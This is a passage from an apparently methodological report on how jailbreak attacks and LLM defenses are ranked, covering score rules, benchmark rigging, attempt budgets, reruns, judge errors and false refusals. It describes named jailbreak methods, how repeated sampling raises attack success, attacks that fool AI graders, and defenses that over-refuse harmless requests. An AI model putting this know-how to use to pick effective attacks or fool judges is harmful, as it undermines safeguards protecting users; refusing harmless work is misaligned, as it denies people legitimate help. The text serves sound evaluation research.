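Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compared the rules by how well they resist cheating. They imagined a developer who trains a model on some of a benchmark's datasets and thereby gets a perfect score on them. They then calculated the smallest number of datasets that would bring each model to the top. One of the benchmarks was MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, and the other was BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks. The table gives the number for the median model:

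| Rule | MMLU subjects | BIG-Bench Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Head-to-head majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over datasets. Without ties or missing results, it gives the same order as mean rank. It resists cheating best here because a model has to overtake many rivals on many datasets to move up. With the mean score, a model can make up its whole deficit on a few datasets where it has much room to improve.

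The result is less clear for models already near the top, which have the most to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place by training on five or fewer tasks under mean win rate, compared with 0.33% under majority, but the intervals around these figures overlap.

The same calculation works for attacks, since a researcher can tune an attack to particular targets. Take PAIR, the weakest of the five HarmBench attacks by mean ASR, and suppose that tuning raises it to 75% on any chosen target, the highest ASR in the table. To come first among the five, it would have to be tuned to:

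- 3 targets under mean ASR
- 8 under mean rank or head-to-head majority
- 10 under the median.

The three targets are the three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, so tuning an attack to a single model family could move it from last place to first in the average that most papers report.

A rule that resists cheating can still be unstable. HELM, a large benchmark of language models, originally used mean win rate because its tasks have different metrics. According to Gordienko and colleagues, a 2025 version switched to mean scores because win rates depended on which models were in the comparison and were sensitive to small changes in scores. Win rates are even less necessary in red teaming tables, where every target is scored with the same metric.

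### Ranking attacks behavior by behavior

The behaviors could vote instead of the targets. With ordinary success-or-failure verdicts, this changes nothing. Suppose $k$ attacks run against one target and tied attacks share the average of their places. On each behavior, the attacks that fail then rank exactly $k/2$ places below those that succeed. An attack's mean rank over all behaviors is therefore

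$$C + \frac{k}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{ASR}_a),$$

where $C$ is the same for every attack. The order is always the order by ASR, and adding a third attack can't reverse the other two. Head-to-head majority also agrees with ASR, because the attack that wins more of the discordant behaviors has the higher success rate.

Ranking by behavior can give a different order when scores have more than two values. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) estimated the risk of a harmful response by sampling many answers to each prompt. They ran nine fixed attacks on three open-weight models with the 100 JailbreakBench behaviors. For each behavior, they ranked the attacks by the risk without a defense, and separately by the risk remaining after a known defense steered the model toward safer openings.

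Both rankings used the same attacks and sampled answers, but their average rank correlation was between 0.585 and 0.791, depending on the model, and an attack moved by 0.79 to 1.52 places on average. The two rankings had no top attack in common in 14.1% of cases for Gemma 3, 13.2% for Gemma 4 and 30.4% for Qwen 3.8. Each model had 2,000 cases, but they reuse the same 100 behaviors with different splits of the answers. Zhou and Wang also chose and tested the attacks on the same behaviors, so the results don't show which attack to use on a new request.

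These reversals matter more for some models than for others. On Gemma 3, choosing the strongest attack for each behavior without considering the defense gave an average risk of 0.57 once the defense was in place, compared with 0.87 when the choice took the defense into account. On Qwen 3.8, where the rankings disagreed most often about the top attack, the corresponding risks were only 0.037 and 0.044. The defense had made nearly every attack ineffective, so changes in their order made little practical difference.

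## Rankings of defenses and models

The same array of verdicts can rank models and defenses instead of attacks. With $k$ attacks, the usual score for target $t$ is its average

$$D_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a=1}^{k}\mathrm{ASR}_{at},$$

and the target with the lowest score ranks first. The attacks now form the sample. Anyone who uses such a ranking to choose a defense expects it to hold for attacks outside the table, so the attacks are a random factor. As with too few targets, testing more behaviors can't make up for too few attacks.

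The attacks in a benchmark are a poor random sample. Researchers often build new attacks by improving old ones, so many resemble each other. A benchmark can also include only attacks that are available and affordable. Mazeika and colleagues left one method out of HarmBench because its full code wasn't public, and others because they cost too much to run. Nor are the attacks independent of the defenses, because people design defenses with current attacks in mind. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) retested several published safeguards that their inventors had tested against the attacks available at the time. For several of these safeguards, that meant a search for an optimized suffix, as in GCG.

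### A defense trained against GCG

HarmBench contains a clear case of this dependence in R2D2, whose training targeted GCG. Seven of the 16 columns in the HarmBench table are GCG, two variants of it and four other methods that optimize the text of a prompt. The averages below, in percent, come from the published table:

| Target | GCG | Seven text optimizers | Other nine columns | All 16 | Highest ASR |
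|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.5 | 13.8 | 4.2 | 8.37 | 32.5 (GCG) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 30.0 | 11.3 | 6.1 | 8.38 | 30.0 (GCG) |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 37.5 | 14.4 | 7.3 | 10.41 | 37.5 (GCG) |
| R2D2 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 31.4 | 18.87 | 60.8 (TAP) |

R2D2 has by far the lowest GCG success rate of the 19 complete targets, but only the fourth-lowest average. Its TAP success rate is the 15th lowest of the 21 open-weight models that have one. On the 200 standard behaviors, GCG never succeeds against R2D2, while TAP succeeds on 76.5%. (The paper's text differs slightly from its table. It puts R2D2 third by average, behind only the two smaller Llama 2 models, and gives its GCG rate as 5.9%.)

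GCG's success rate is 69.5% on Zephyr 7B, a similar model without R2D2's defensive training, and 5.5% on R2D2. TAP's rate falls much less, from 66.5% to 60.8%. The protection extends beyond text optimizers, since AutoDAN's rate drops from 75.0% to 17.0%. But Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are smaller for attacks unlike GCG, and suggest training against several kinds of attack.

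R2D2's rank therefore depends on how many methods related to GCG are in the table. The seven included here make up 44% of the columns. R2D2 would rank first if they received more than about 75% of the weight, and it would be far ahead of every other model if they were the only methods tested.

The two smaller Llama 2 models are practically tied, with averages 0.01 points apart. The 7B model does better in 11 of the 16 columns, and the five where it does worse are all for text optimizers. Dropping GCG from the table would put the 7B model first, and dropping PAIR would put the 13B model first.

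The formulas for resampling targets also work for attacks. R2D2's average is 8.5 points higher than Llama 2 70B Chat's. Treating the 16 columns as independent gives this gap a standard error of 5.7 points. Sorting them into six groups of similar methods, with the text optimizers as one group and PAIR and both versions of TAP as another, raises it to 11.7 points. This second estimate is rough, because six groups are few and other groupings are possible. It still suggests that the 16 columns contain much less information about new attacks than 16 unrelated attacks would.

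*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reduces this duplication by grouping attacks and choosing effective ones to represent each group before comparing defenses. The choice of representatives can still affect the result, because the most effective attack on ordinary models may not be the most effective on a defended one. For example, TAP-Transfer beats TAP on Zephyr (69.3% to 66.5%) but loses on R2D2 (54.3% to 60.8%).

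### The average or the worst attack

An average over attacks describes an attacker who picks one at random. Real attackers can look for the one that works, which makes the highest success rate a more natural score for a defense:

$$M_t = \max_a \mathrm{ASR}_{at}.$$

By this score, R2D2 drops to sixth of the 19 complete targets, just behind Koala 7B, although R2D2's average is 18.9% and Koala's is 46.9%. The ranking is fair for an attacker who has TAP, but it doesn't reflect R2D2's resistance to most of the other attacks.

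The maximum also depends heavily on single entries in the table. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. These are the four with the lowest averages, in percent, with the last column calculated from the published table:

| Model | Average of 13 attacks | Highest ASR | Highest ASR without ReNeLLM |
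|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 16.8 | 68.5 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2 | 79.5 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1 | 73.0 | 73.0 |

Of the four models, Claude ranks second by average and fourth by worst attack. Without ReNeLLM, Claude would rank first by worst attack and Gemini would fall from first to third, but the order by average would stay the same. A bootstrap of the 13 attacks would reveal some of this instability, because it leaves ReNeLLM out of 35% of draws. But no draw can have a higher maximum than the one observed, so the bootstrap can't account for stronger attacks that the study didn't include.

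The winner's curse affects the maximum too. Suppose a researcher tests two defenses with ten attacks on 200 behaviors:

- Against defense A, one attack has a true success rate of 30% and the other nine have 10%.
- Against defense B, all ten attacks have a true success rate of 30%.

The true worst case is 30% for both defenses. Defense A's measured maximum will average about 30%, because only one attack has a realistic chance of being highest. Defense B's will average about 35% if the verdicts are independent. Defense B will look worse in about ten studies out of 11, because ten of the 11 equally noisy success rates that could be the highest are from defense B. The maximum is also noisier than the average over all ten attacks. For defense A, the standard errors are 3.2 points for the maximum and 0.7 points for the average.

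Splitting the list of behaviors removes this upward bias, as it does for tuned attacks, but it does not correct the opposite error, which comes from attacks missing from the table. R2D2's worst case would be 5.5% with only the seven text optimizers, and adding TAP raises it to 60.8%. Another attack can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, so a defense tested with five attacks has an unfair advantage over one tested with 20.

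### An attacker who can try everything

The maximum assumes that the attacker uses the same attack for every request. A more flexible attacker could try all of them on each behavior and would succeed whenever any one of them works:

$$U_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\max_a x_{atb}.$$

Suppose ten attacks each succeed on 10% of behaviors, so that the average and the maximum are both 10%. If they all succeed on the same behaviors, $U_t$ is also 10%. If their successes are independent, $U_t$ is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, and with 20 such attacks it would be 88%. If no two attacks succeed on the same behavior, $U_t$ is 100%. These cases look the same in a table of success rates, which is another reason to publish the verdicts for each behavior.

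Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested guards, which are classifiers that screen requests before a model answers them. They ran 11 attacks on two models that process both images and text, using 100 HarmBench behaviors. With the best single guard in place, the average attack succeeded on 17% to 20% of behaviors, but at least one attack succeeded on 66% for one model and 82% for the other. Different configurations of the same attack can also work on different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested several configurations of two attacks on three models, and pooling an attack's configurations added 18 to 33 percentage points to the success rate of its best single configuration.

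The two scores can also move in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened one setting of a defense called SemanticSmooth, the average attack success rate fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the share of behaviors that at least one attack broke rose from 81% to 83%. A change of two behaviors in 100 is too small to show that the setting made the defense worse, but a similar disagreement between the scores could reverse a close ranking.

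Zhang and colleagues use the any-attack score for their headline results. Of these scores, it most realistically represents a determined attacker who can use the whole suite, although it gives that attacker more attempts than a single attack would. It also depends even more than the maximum does on which attacks the suite contains. A defense ranking is therefore easier to interpret if it gives the average, the maximum and the any-attack score for one common suite. None of these scores covers attacks not yet developed. Defenses that do well against fixed attacks often do much worse against attacks adapted to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found for 12 published defenses.

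### Changing the model or the benchmark

A defense's rank can also depend on the model it protects. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested five defenses on a Mistral model and a Llama model, and measured how much each one reduced the success rate of 13 attacks. SelfReminder, which adds safety instructions to the system prompt, cut success rates by an average of 31% on Mistral, the smallest reduction of the five. On Llama it cut them by 91%, one percentage point less than the best defense. When the defenses were ranked by their smallest reduction for any single attack, SelfReminder came last on Mistral and first on Llama. The researchers suggest that it works better on Llama because that model already has stronger safety training.

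*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* tested how much rankings of models without added defenses depend on the benchmark. It combined the prompts of five safety benchmarks with each benchmark's scoring method and ranked 13 open-weight models under the combinations. It excluded one scoring method from the rankings because that method labeled almost every answer unsafe.

The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose makers had altered them to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, ranged over nine positions, while another finance model and a medical model each ranged over six.

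These ranges exaggerate the instability a little, because each depends on a model's best and worst result over 20 combinations. The standard deviation of WiroAI-Finance's rank was about 2.6 places, compared with 3.7 for a model placed at random each time. The stability at the unsafe end is also partly a product of the study's design, because it included models altered to stop refusing, which can be identified without a benchmark. A developer choosing between ordinary models is more likely to compare those in the middle, where the order was least reliable.

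Agreement between benchmarks also varied with the kind of harm. When the study ranked models on fraud alone, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, compared with 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. The study calls this analysis exploratory because it matched categories by name, and the definition of "privacy" can differ between benchmarks.

Weak models are also hard to rank because they often give garbled or irrelevant answers, which are neither harmful nor refusals. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 models with at most four billion parameters and labeled such answers ambiguous. In a subset of 16 models, 55% of the HarmBench answers were ambiguous. A model's rank varied by 7.4 places on average, depending on whether these answers were counted as safe, harmful or something in between, or were left out. On Simple Safety Tests, a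 list of short and obviously unsafe requests, only 6% of answers were ambiguous and the average variation was 0.75 places. An ordinary ASR counts all ambiguous answers as failures of the attack, so a model can rank as robust because it is too weak to answer properly.

### Harmless requests

A defense that refused every request would have an ASR of zero and rank first under any rule. A ranking of defenses therefore also has to report the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a defended model declines. Researchers should measure this rate on the same configuration as the ASR, and report which harmless requests they used and how many the undefended model declined.

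*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports ASRs and false refusal rates for three defenses on two models. The ASRs below are for a fixed set of 300 HarmBench prompts, and the false refusal rates are for 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones.

| Defense | Qwen: ASR | Qwen: false refusals | Llama: ASR | Llama: false refusals |
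|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 25.6% |

The defenses rank in the same order by ASR on both models, with the layered defense first. On Qwen, defenses with lower ASR have more false refusals, so no defense is better than another on both measures. On Llama, spotlighting beats self-reminder on both. Its ASR is lower by only three behaviors in 300, but it falsely refuses 23 fewer prompts out of 250, a difference that is significant under the McNemar test however the two sets of refusals overlap ($p$ is at most about 0.02).

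To get a single order, someone has to decide how bad a false refusal is. If one point of false refusals counts as much as $\lambda$ points of ASR, the layered defense ranks above spotlighting when

$$\lambda < \frac{\text{its lead in ASR}}{\text{its excess of false refusals}}.$$

The limit is 1.47 on Qwen and 0.25 on Llama. A developer who sets $\lambda$ at 0.5 would choose the layered defense for Qwen and spotlighting for Llama. Most services receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones, which is a reason to choose a high $\lambda$. But everyday requests rarely look like attacks, so their false-refusal rate should be lower than the one in the table.

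When Bayoumi and colleagues allowed the attacker ten attempts, two defenses switched order on one model. The pair was presumably self-reminder and spotlighting on Llama, and their gap of three behaviors was already too small to rank them.

The trade-off is worse under the any-attack score. None of the combinations of guard, model and preprocessing that Zhang and colleagues compared brought that score down to 40% while keeping false refusals below 70%. However, their harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, and the two models refused 26% and 60% of them with no guard, so those refusals shouldn't be attributed to the defenses.

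Refusals also complicate comparisons between models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* attributes much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to search-based attacks to its refusal to engage, and treats refusal rate and robustness as different quantities. A robust model should arguably refuse harmful requests, but the distinction matters if the model also refuses more harmless ones, which a test of only harmful requests can't show.

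The false-refusal rate is also missing for R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues checked its general usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, where it scored 6.0 against 6.5 for a comparable Mistral model. That suggests a modest loss of ability, but the scores don't measure how often R2D2 refuses harmless requests.

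## Attempt budgets, reruns and judges

Resampling behaviors or targets reuses existing verdicts. Each verdict comes from one run of an attack with a set number of attempts, scored by one judge's criteria for success. A bootstrap of the saved verdicts can't show whether a different number of attempts or a different judge would change the ranking of the attacks.

### How success grows with attempts

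Suppose an attack has probability $p$ of succeeding each time it tries a behavior, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability $1-p$ and fails $K$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, even though the attack itself has not improved.

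Behaviors differ in difficulty, so each has its own probability $p_b$. With a budget of $K$ attempts, the expected ASR is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(K)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_b)^K\big].$$

The ranking of two attacks can reverse as $K$ grows. Suppose Quiz works every time on 60% of the library's novels and never on the rest, while Repeat has a 5% chance per attempt on every novel. With one attempt, Quiz leads 60% to 5%. Repeat overtakes it at the 18th attempt and reaches 99.4% at the 100th. If each attack had the same chance of success on every novel and every attempt, the attack with the higher chance would lead at every budget. A reversal therefore means that difficulty varies between behaviors or that an attack's chances change between attempts, as they can for PAIR and TAP, which use failed attempts to guide later ones.

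Requests do vary in difficulty. When Nguyen and colleagues raised DeepInception's budget on Vicuna 7B from one response per request to five, its ASR rose from 32% to 66%. If all requests had been equally hard, the formula would give 85%.

In the same experiment, the ranking of two attacks reversed when they were given the same response limit. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses, while DeepInception scored 32% with one. When both had at most five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Both leads are significant in a McNemar test on the 50 requests, however much the two attacks' successes overlap ($p$ is at most about 0.03 for the first and below 0.001 for the second). But Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the runs, and they also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the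 whole drop.

### One attempt against 392

*Comparison requires valid measurement* describes the case of one attempt against the best of 392. The inventors of Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how the target picks its words, reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. They judged GCG on a single response per request, but for their own attack they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392. With 392 responses, a request with a 1% chance of success on each response would yield at least one success 98% of the time.

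A follow-up experiment in the same paper separated the effect of the settings from the effect of the number of attempts by drawing 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (higher temperature makes word choice more random). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and 49 attempts are enough to turn many small chances into successes.

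Extra attempts can substitute for an attack. The paper describes a comparison of 17 jailbreaks that gave each jailbreak roughly 50 attempts per request but the plain request only one. When the plain requests got 50 attempts each at a high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once on Llama 2 7B Chat. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. Because the judges were different, the plain request's exact rank is unknown, but it would plausibly beat most of the jailbreaks.

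Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. By their strictest judge, half of the requests succeeded at least once. By the same judge, none of the eight attacks they tested had a success rate above 30% on that model, though the attacks got between one and 25 responses per request. A ranking of attacks should include the plain request, with as many attempts as the attacks get.

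### Fair-ASR at six budgets

Fair-ASR removes the mismatch by giving every attack the same target-call budget, but the ranking still depends on the size of that budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues found that TAP leads Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% with five calls but trails it by 91.5% to 96.0% with 100. TAP's lead at five calls is significant under a McNemar test no matter how the two attacks' successes overlap ($p$ is at most about 0.02). Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls is the nine-behavior gap discussed earlier, which is significant only if the two attacks share enough failures. With 100 calls, both attacks succeed on nearly all behaviors, so their order depends on a few very hard ones.

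He and colleagues also published rankings at six budgets for the eight attacks that don't rely on a short list of fixed templates. These are average ASRs over the five targets on JailbreakBench, in percent:

| Attack | 1 call | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4 | 83.8 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 |
| Best-of-N | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 65.4 | 77.2 |
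| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8 | 26.6 | 34.4 | 44.6 | 54.4 | 60.6 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 47.8 | 54.4 |
| AutoDAN | 2.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 44.2 |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6 | 17.4 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 33.2 | 39.8 |

ReNeLLM ranks first throughout, while PAIR ranks last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Seven of the 28 pairs of methods change order between one call and 100, so Kendall's tau is 0.5.

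Some swaps in rank between call budgets are too small to mean anything. On GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP trails ReNeLLM at 10 calls, leads at 15 and trails again at 20, but the gap at those budgets is at most about one percentage point, or three successes in 300.

Methods also differ in how many calls they make to the model that writes their prompts. To reach 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needs a budget of one target call per request and PAIR needs 13, but ReNeLLM makes an average of 17.5 calls to the prompt-writing model and PAIR makes 7.1. An outsider who risks being banned after a few refused requests has reason to prefer ReNeLLM, while a developer with unlimited access to the target might prefer PAIR because it makes fewer calls to the prompt-writing model.

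Researchers don't have to choose one budget in advance. If an attack stops at its first success, they can record which call succeeded for each behavior and use that to calculate the ASR at every smaller budget.

### Running the same attack again

Most attacks involve chance, so a second run on the same behaviors gives different verdicts. Three kinds of variation affect an ASR averaged over $R$ runs and $n$ behaviors:

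$$\frac{\sigma_U^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{nR}.$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ comes from differences between behaviors, $\sigma_E^2$ from luck on individual behaviors, and $\sigma_U^2$ from luck that affects a whole run. A bootstrap of one run's verdicts captures $\sigma_E^2$, because luck on individual behaviors adds to the scatter between them, but it misses $\sigma_U^2$ because it holds the run fixed. Adding behaviors doesn't reduce $\sigma_U^2$, just as it doesn't reduce the variance between targets.

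How much this matters depends on the attack. PAIR starts afresh on each behavior, so a bad start affects only one result. Rainbow Teaming first builds an archive of strategies and reuses it across behaviors, so a poor archive can lower its success on all of them. On gpt-oss-120b, He and colleagues report that Rainbow Teaming succeeded on none of HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors but on 47 of JailbreakBench's 100, with the same attacker model, judge and budget. No other attack in the two tables differs by more than 16 points on that target. A failed archive is a plausible explanation, although the behaviors differ too. Bootstrapping over behaviors can't detect a failed archive, because every resample of the 200 failures also gives 0%. If Rainbow Teaming had scored 47% on HarmBench for this target, its HarmBench average would rise from 65.9% to 75.3% and pass TAP's 70.3%.

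*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* measured how much an attack's results vary between reruns. It ran a genetic search similar to AutoDAN three times on 100 behaviors against an undefended Vicuna 7B, with a new random seed each time. The attack succeeded about 74% of the time, and verdicts from different runs had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62. Those figures imply that about 15 of the 100 behaviors changed verdict from one run to the next. If the changes were independent, the difference in ASR between two runs would have a standard deviation of nearly four percentage points. When identical responses were judged twice, the verdicts had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the change came from the attack rather than the judge.

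The study also shows how misleading two runs can be. It tested whether the failures of two safeguards correlate more strongly across behaviors than the results of two attack runs without a safeguard. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the runs with the first two seeds had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run correlated with the first two at 0.24 and 0.17, which lowered the average to 0.30, and eight of the 21 safeguard pairs exceeded that. The attack succeeded on only about 15 behaviors per run, so a few changed verdicts could shift the correlation substantially. Two runs give only one correlation, so they cannot show how much it varies from one pair of runs to another.

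Having the target always pick its most probable next word doesn't fully solve the problem. In the same study, 6.3% of responses still changed when the researchers sent identical prompts again. Grouping the prompts differently on the hardware slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change which of two nearly tied words the target picks.

A two-level bootstrap resamples whole runs as well as test items, so it includes the random variation that all items in a run share. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, used a multi-level bootstrap to compare ways of formatting the instructions for an AI grader. For each format, they ran an automated attack 18 times, using three attacker models and six seeds. Each run searched for one text that would fool the grader on every question, and they scored that text on 60 questions the search hadn't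 used.

When GPT-5.4 graded mathematics answers, the attack's average success rate was 28% with one format and 43% with another, but the standard deviations between runs were 36 and 42 points. The difference between one run on each format would therefore have a standard deviation of about 55 points, so a single run of each would give almost no evidence about which format is safer. Even with 18 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points. This is close to a worst case for variation between runs, because each run uses one text on every question, and a strong or weak text affects all the results together. An attack that starts afresh on each behavior should vary less.

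In one study, reruns changed scores without changing ranks. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks on five open models with five seeds. ASRs differed between seeds by up to 20 points in most configurations, and by 50 for Best-of-N with the larger of two judges, but the order of the configurations stayed the same. They also tested a stricter definition of success, under which a judge has to label an attack harmful ten times in a row. This made no difference when the judge was deterministic, but raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the ASR of the Crescendo attack from 86% to 32% under this definition. A large fall is possible even with a fairly consistent judge, because one that labels a response harmful 90% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The order of PAIR, TAP and Best-of-N did not change under the stricter definition.

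This is encouraging, but the test set seems to have been very small. The main text mentions ten prompts, while the formula for the intervals uses 1,000, more than JailbreakBench contains. Monteuuis and colleagues also rank PAIR first, followed by TAP and Best-of-N, while Fair-ASR reports the reverse order on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 calls, so a ranking that stays the same in every rerun of one protocol can still be reversed under another.

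### When judge errors change the order

A judge can wrongly accept a harmless response or miss a harmful one. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of real failures that it accepts. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected ASR for one response per behavior is

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha).$$

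*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time. The judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly, but the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide these different error rates.

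If the error rates are the same for attacks A and B, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}_A-\mathrm{ASR}_B]=(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A-\alpha_B).$$

If an imperfect judge has the same error rates on every attack and target, and accepts real successes more often than failures, it shrinks a method's lead but doesn't reverse it on average. For example, if the judge accepts 80% of real successes and 20% of failures, a true lead of ten points becomes six. The judge can reverse the order systematically only if its error rates differ between attacks or targets.

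This helps explain the results of *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, an April 2026 study in which a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored six models' answers to 400 HarmBench behaviors using 12 differently worded sets of judging instructions. The measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. But the wordings that raised one model's rate usually raised the others' too, and Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings averaged 0.89. This means that, on average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order between two rankings.

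The reversals were in the middle of the ranking. The study calls the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 "not robust" because at least two of the 12 wordings disagreed on it in 83.6% of bootstrap samples. That criterion is easy to meet when two models are as close as these. In the published rates, Sonnet looks safer under nine wordings, the models tie under one, and GLM-5 looks safer under two, by 0.2 and 1.8 points. In a second experiment that also used other judge models, average tau fell to 0.74. Because this study ranked models under plain requests, it doesn't show what would happen to a ranking of attacks, whose outputs can differ much more in style.

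Even if a judge's error rate per response is constant, its errors can inflate success rates more for attacks that make more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 39.5% of behaviors with 50 responses each. This would rise to 63% with Fair-ASR's budget of 100, compared with 8% for an attack that stops after eight templates.

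Errors of that size are unlikely on ordinary refusals. Rainbow Teaming failed completely on gpt-oss-120b, which means that Fair-ASR's judge rejected 20,000 responses in a row. Such errors are more likely on garbled or evasive answers, which some attacks produce far more often than others.

### Eight attacks, three judges

Nguyen and colleagues provide the most striking example of a ranking that depends on the judge. In October 2026 they reported running eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B with 50 AdvBench requests, and scoring the results in three ways:

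- Keyword matching counts a success when a response contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- A classifier, trained on people's preferences between answers, gives each response a risk score and counts a success above 0.5.
- The rubric judge is the language model Qwen3-30B with written instructions from an earlier benchmark, StrongREJECT. It checks whether the response refuses, and rates how specific and convincing it is.

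For the rubric, let $r$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ and $c$ be the ratings for specificity and convincingness, from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

and a response succeeds if $z$ exceeds 0.5. Two middling ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, which isn't enough.

Each percentage below combines 150 outcomes and is followed by the attack's rank in brackets. The ranks and most of the averages were calculated for this report from the published rates.

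| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0 (1) | 62.7 (1) | 2.7 (8) |
| PAIR | 91.3 (2) | 46.0 (2) | 20.7 (6) |
| Rewriting | 88.0 (3) | 15.3 (4) | 22.7 (5) |
| GCG | 66.0 (4, tied) | 21.3 (3) | 26.7 (4) |
| DeepInception | 66.0 (4, tied) | 0.0 (8) | 37.3 (2) |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 (6) | 6.7 (5, tied) | 36.7 (3) |
| Persuasion | 62.0 (7) | 6.7 (5, tied) | 52.7 (1) |
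| Harmful examples | 14.0 (8) | 1.3 (7) | 15.3 (7) |

Translation, which puts the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, drops from first to last. Nguyen and colleagues looked at its final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Such responses contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone do harm.

Keyword matching and the rubric judge rank 20 of the 27 untied pairs of methods in opposite orders. Even without translation, they disagree on 13 of 20. The classifier and the rubric judge differ in more than strictness, since the classifier counts no successes for DeepInception and 94 for translation, while the rubric judge counts 56 for DeepInception and four for translation.

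Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that any of these differences are statistically significant, and they ran the full experiment only once. Some of the differences are too large to be explained by the choice of requests. Translation leads persuasion by 34 points under keyword matching and trails it by 50 points under the rubric, and both gaps exceed two standard errors even assuming each request's results were identical on all three models. But DeepInception's lead over AutoDAN under the rubric is only one success in 150.

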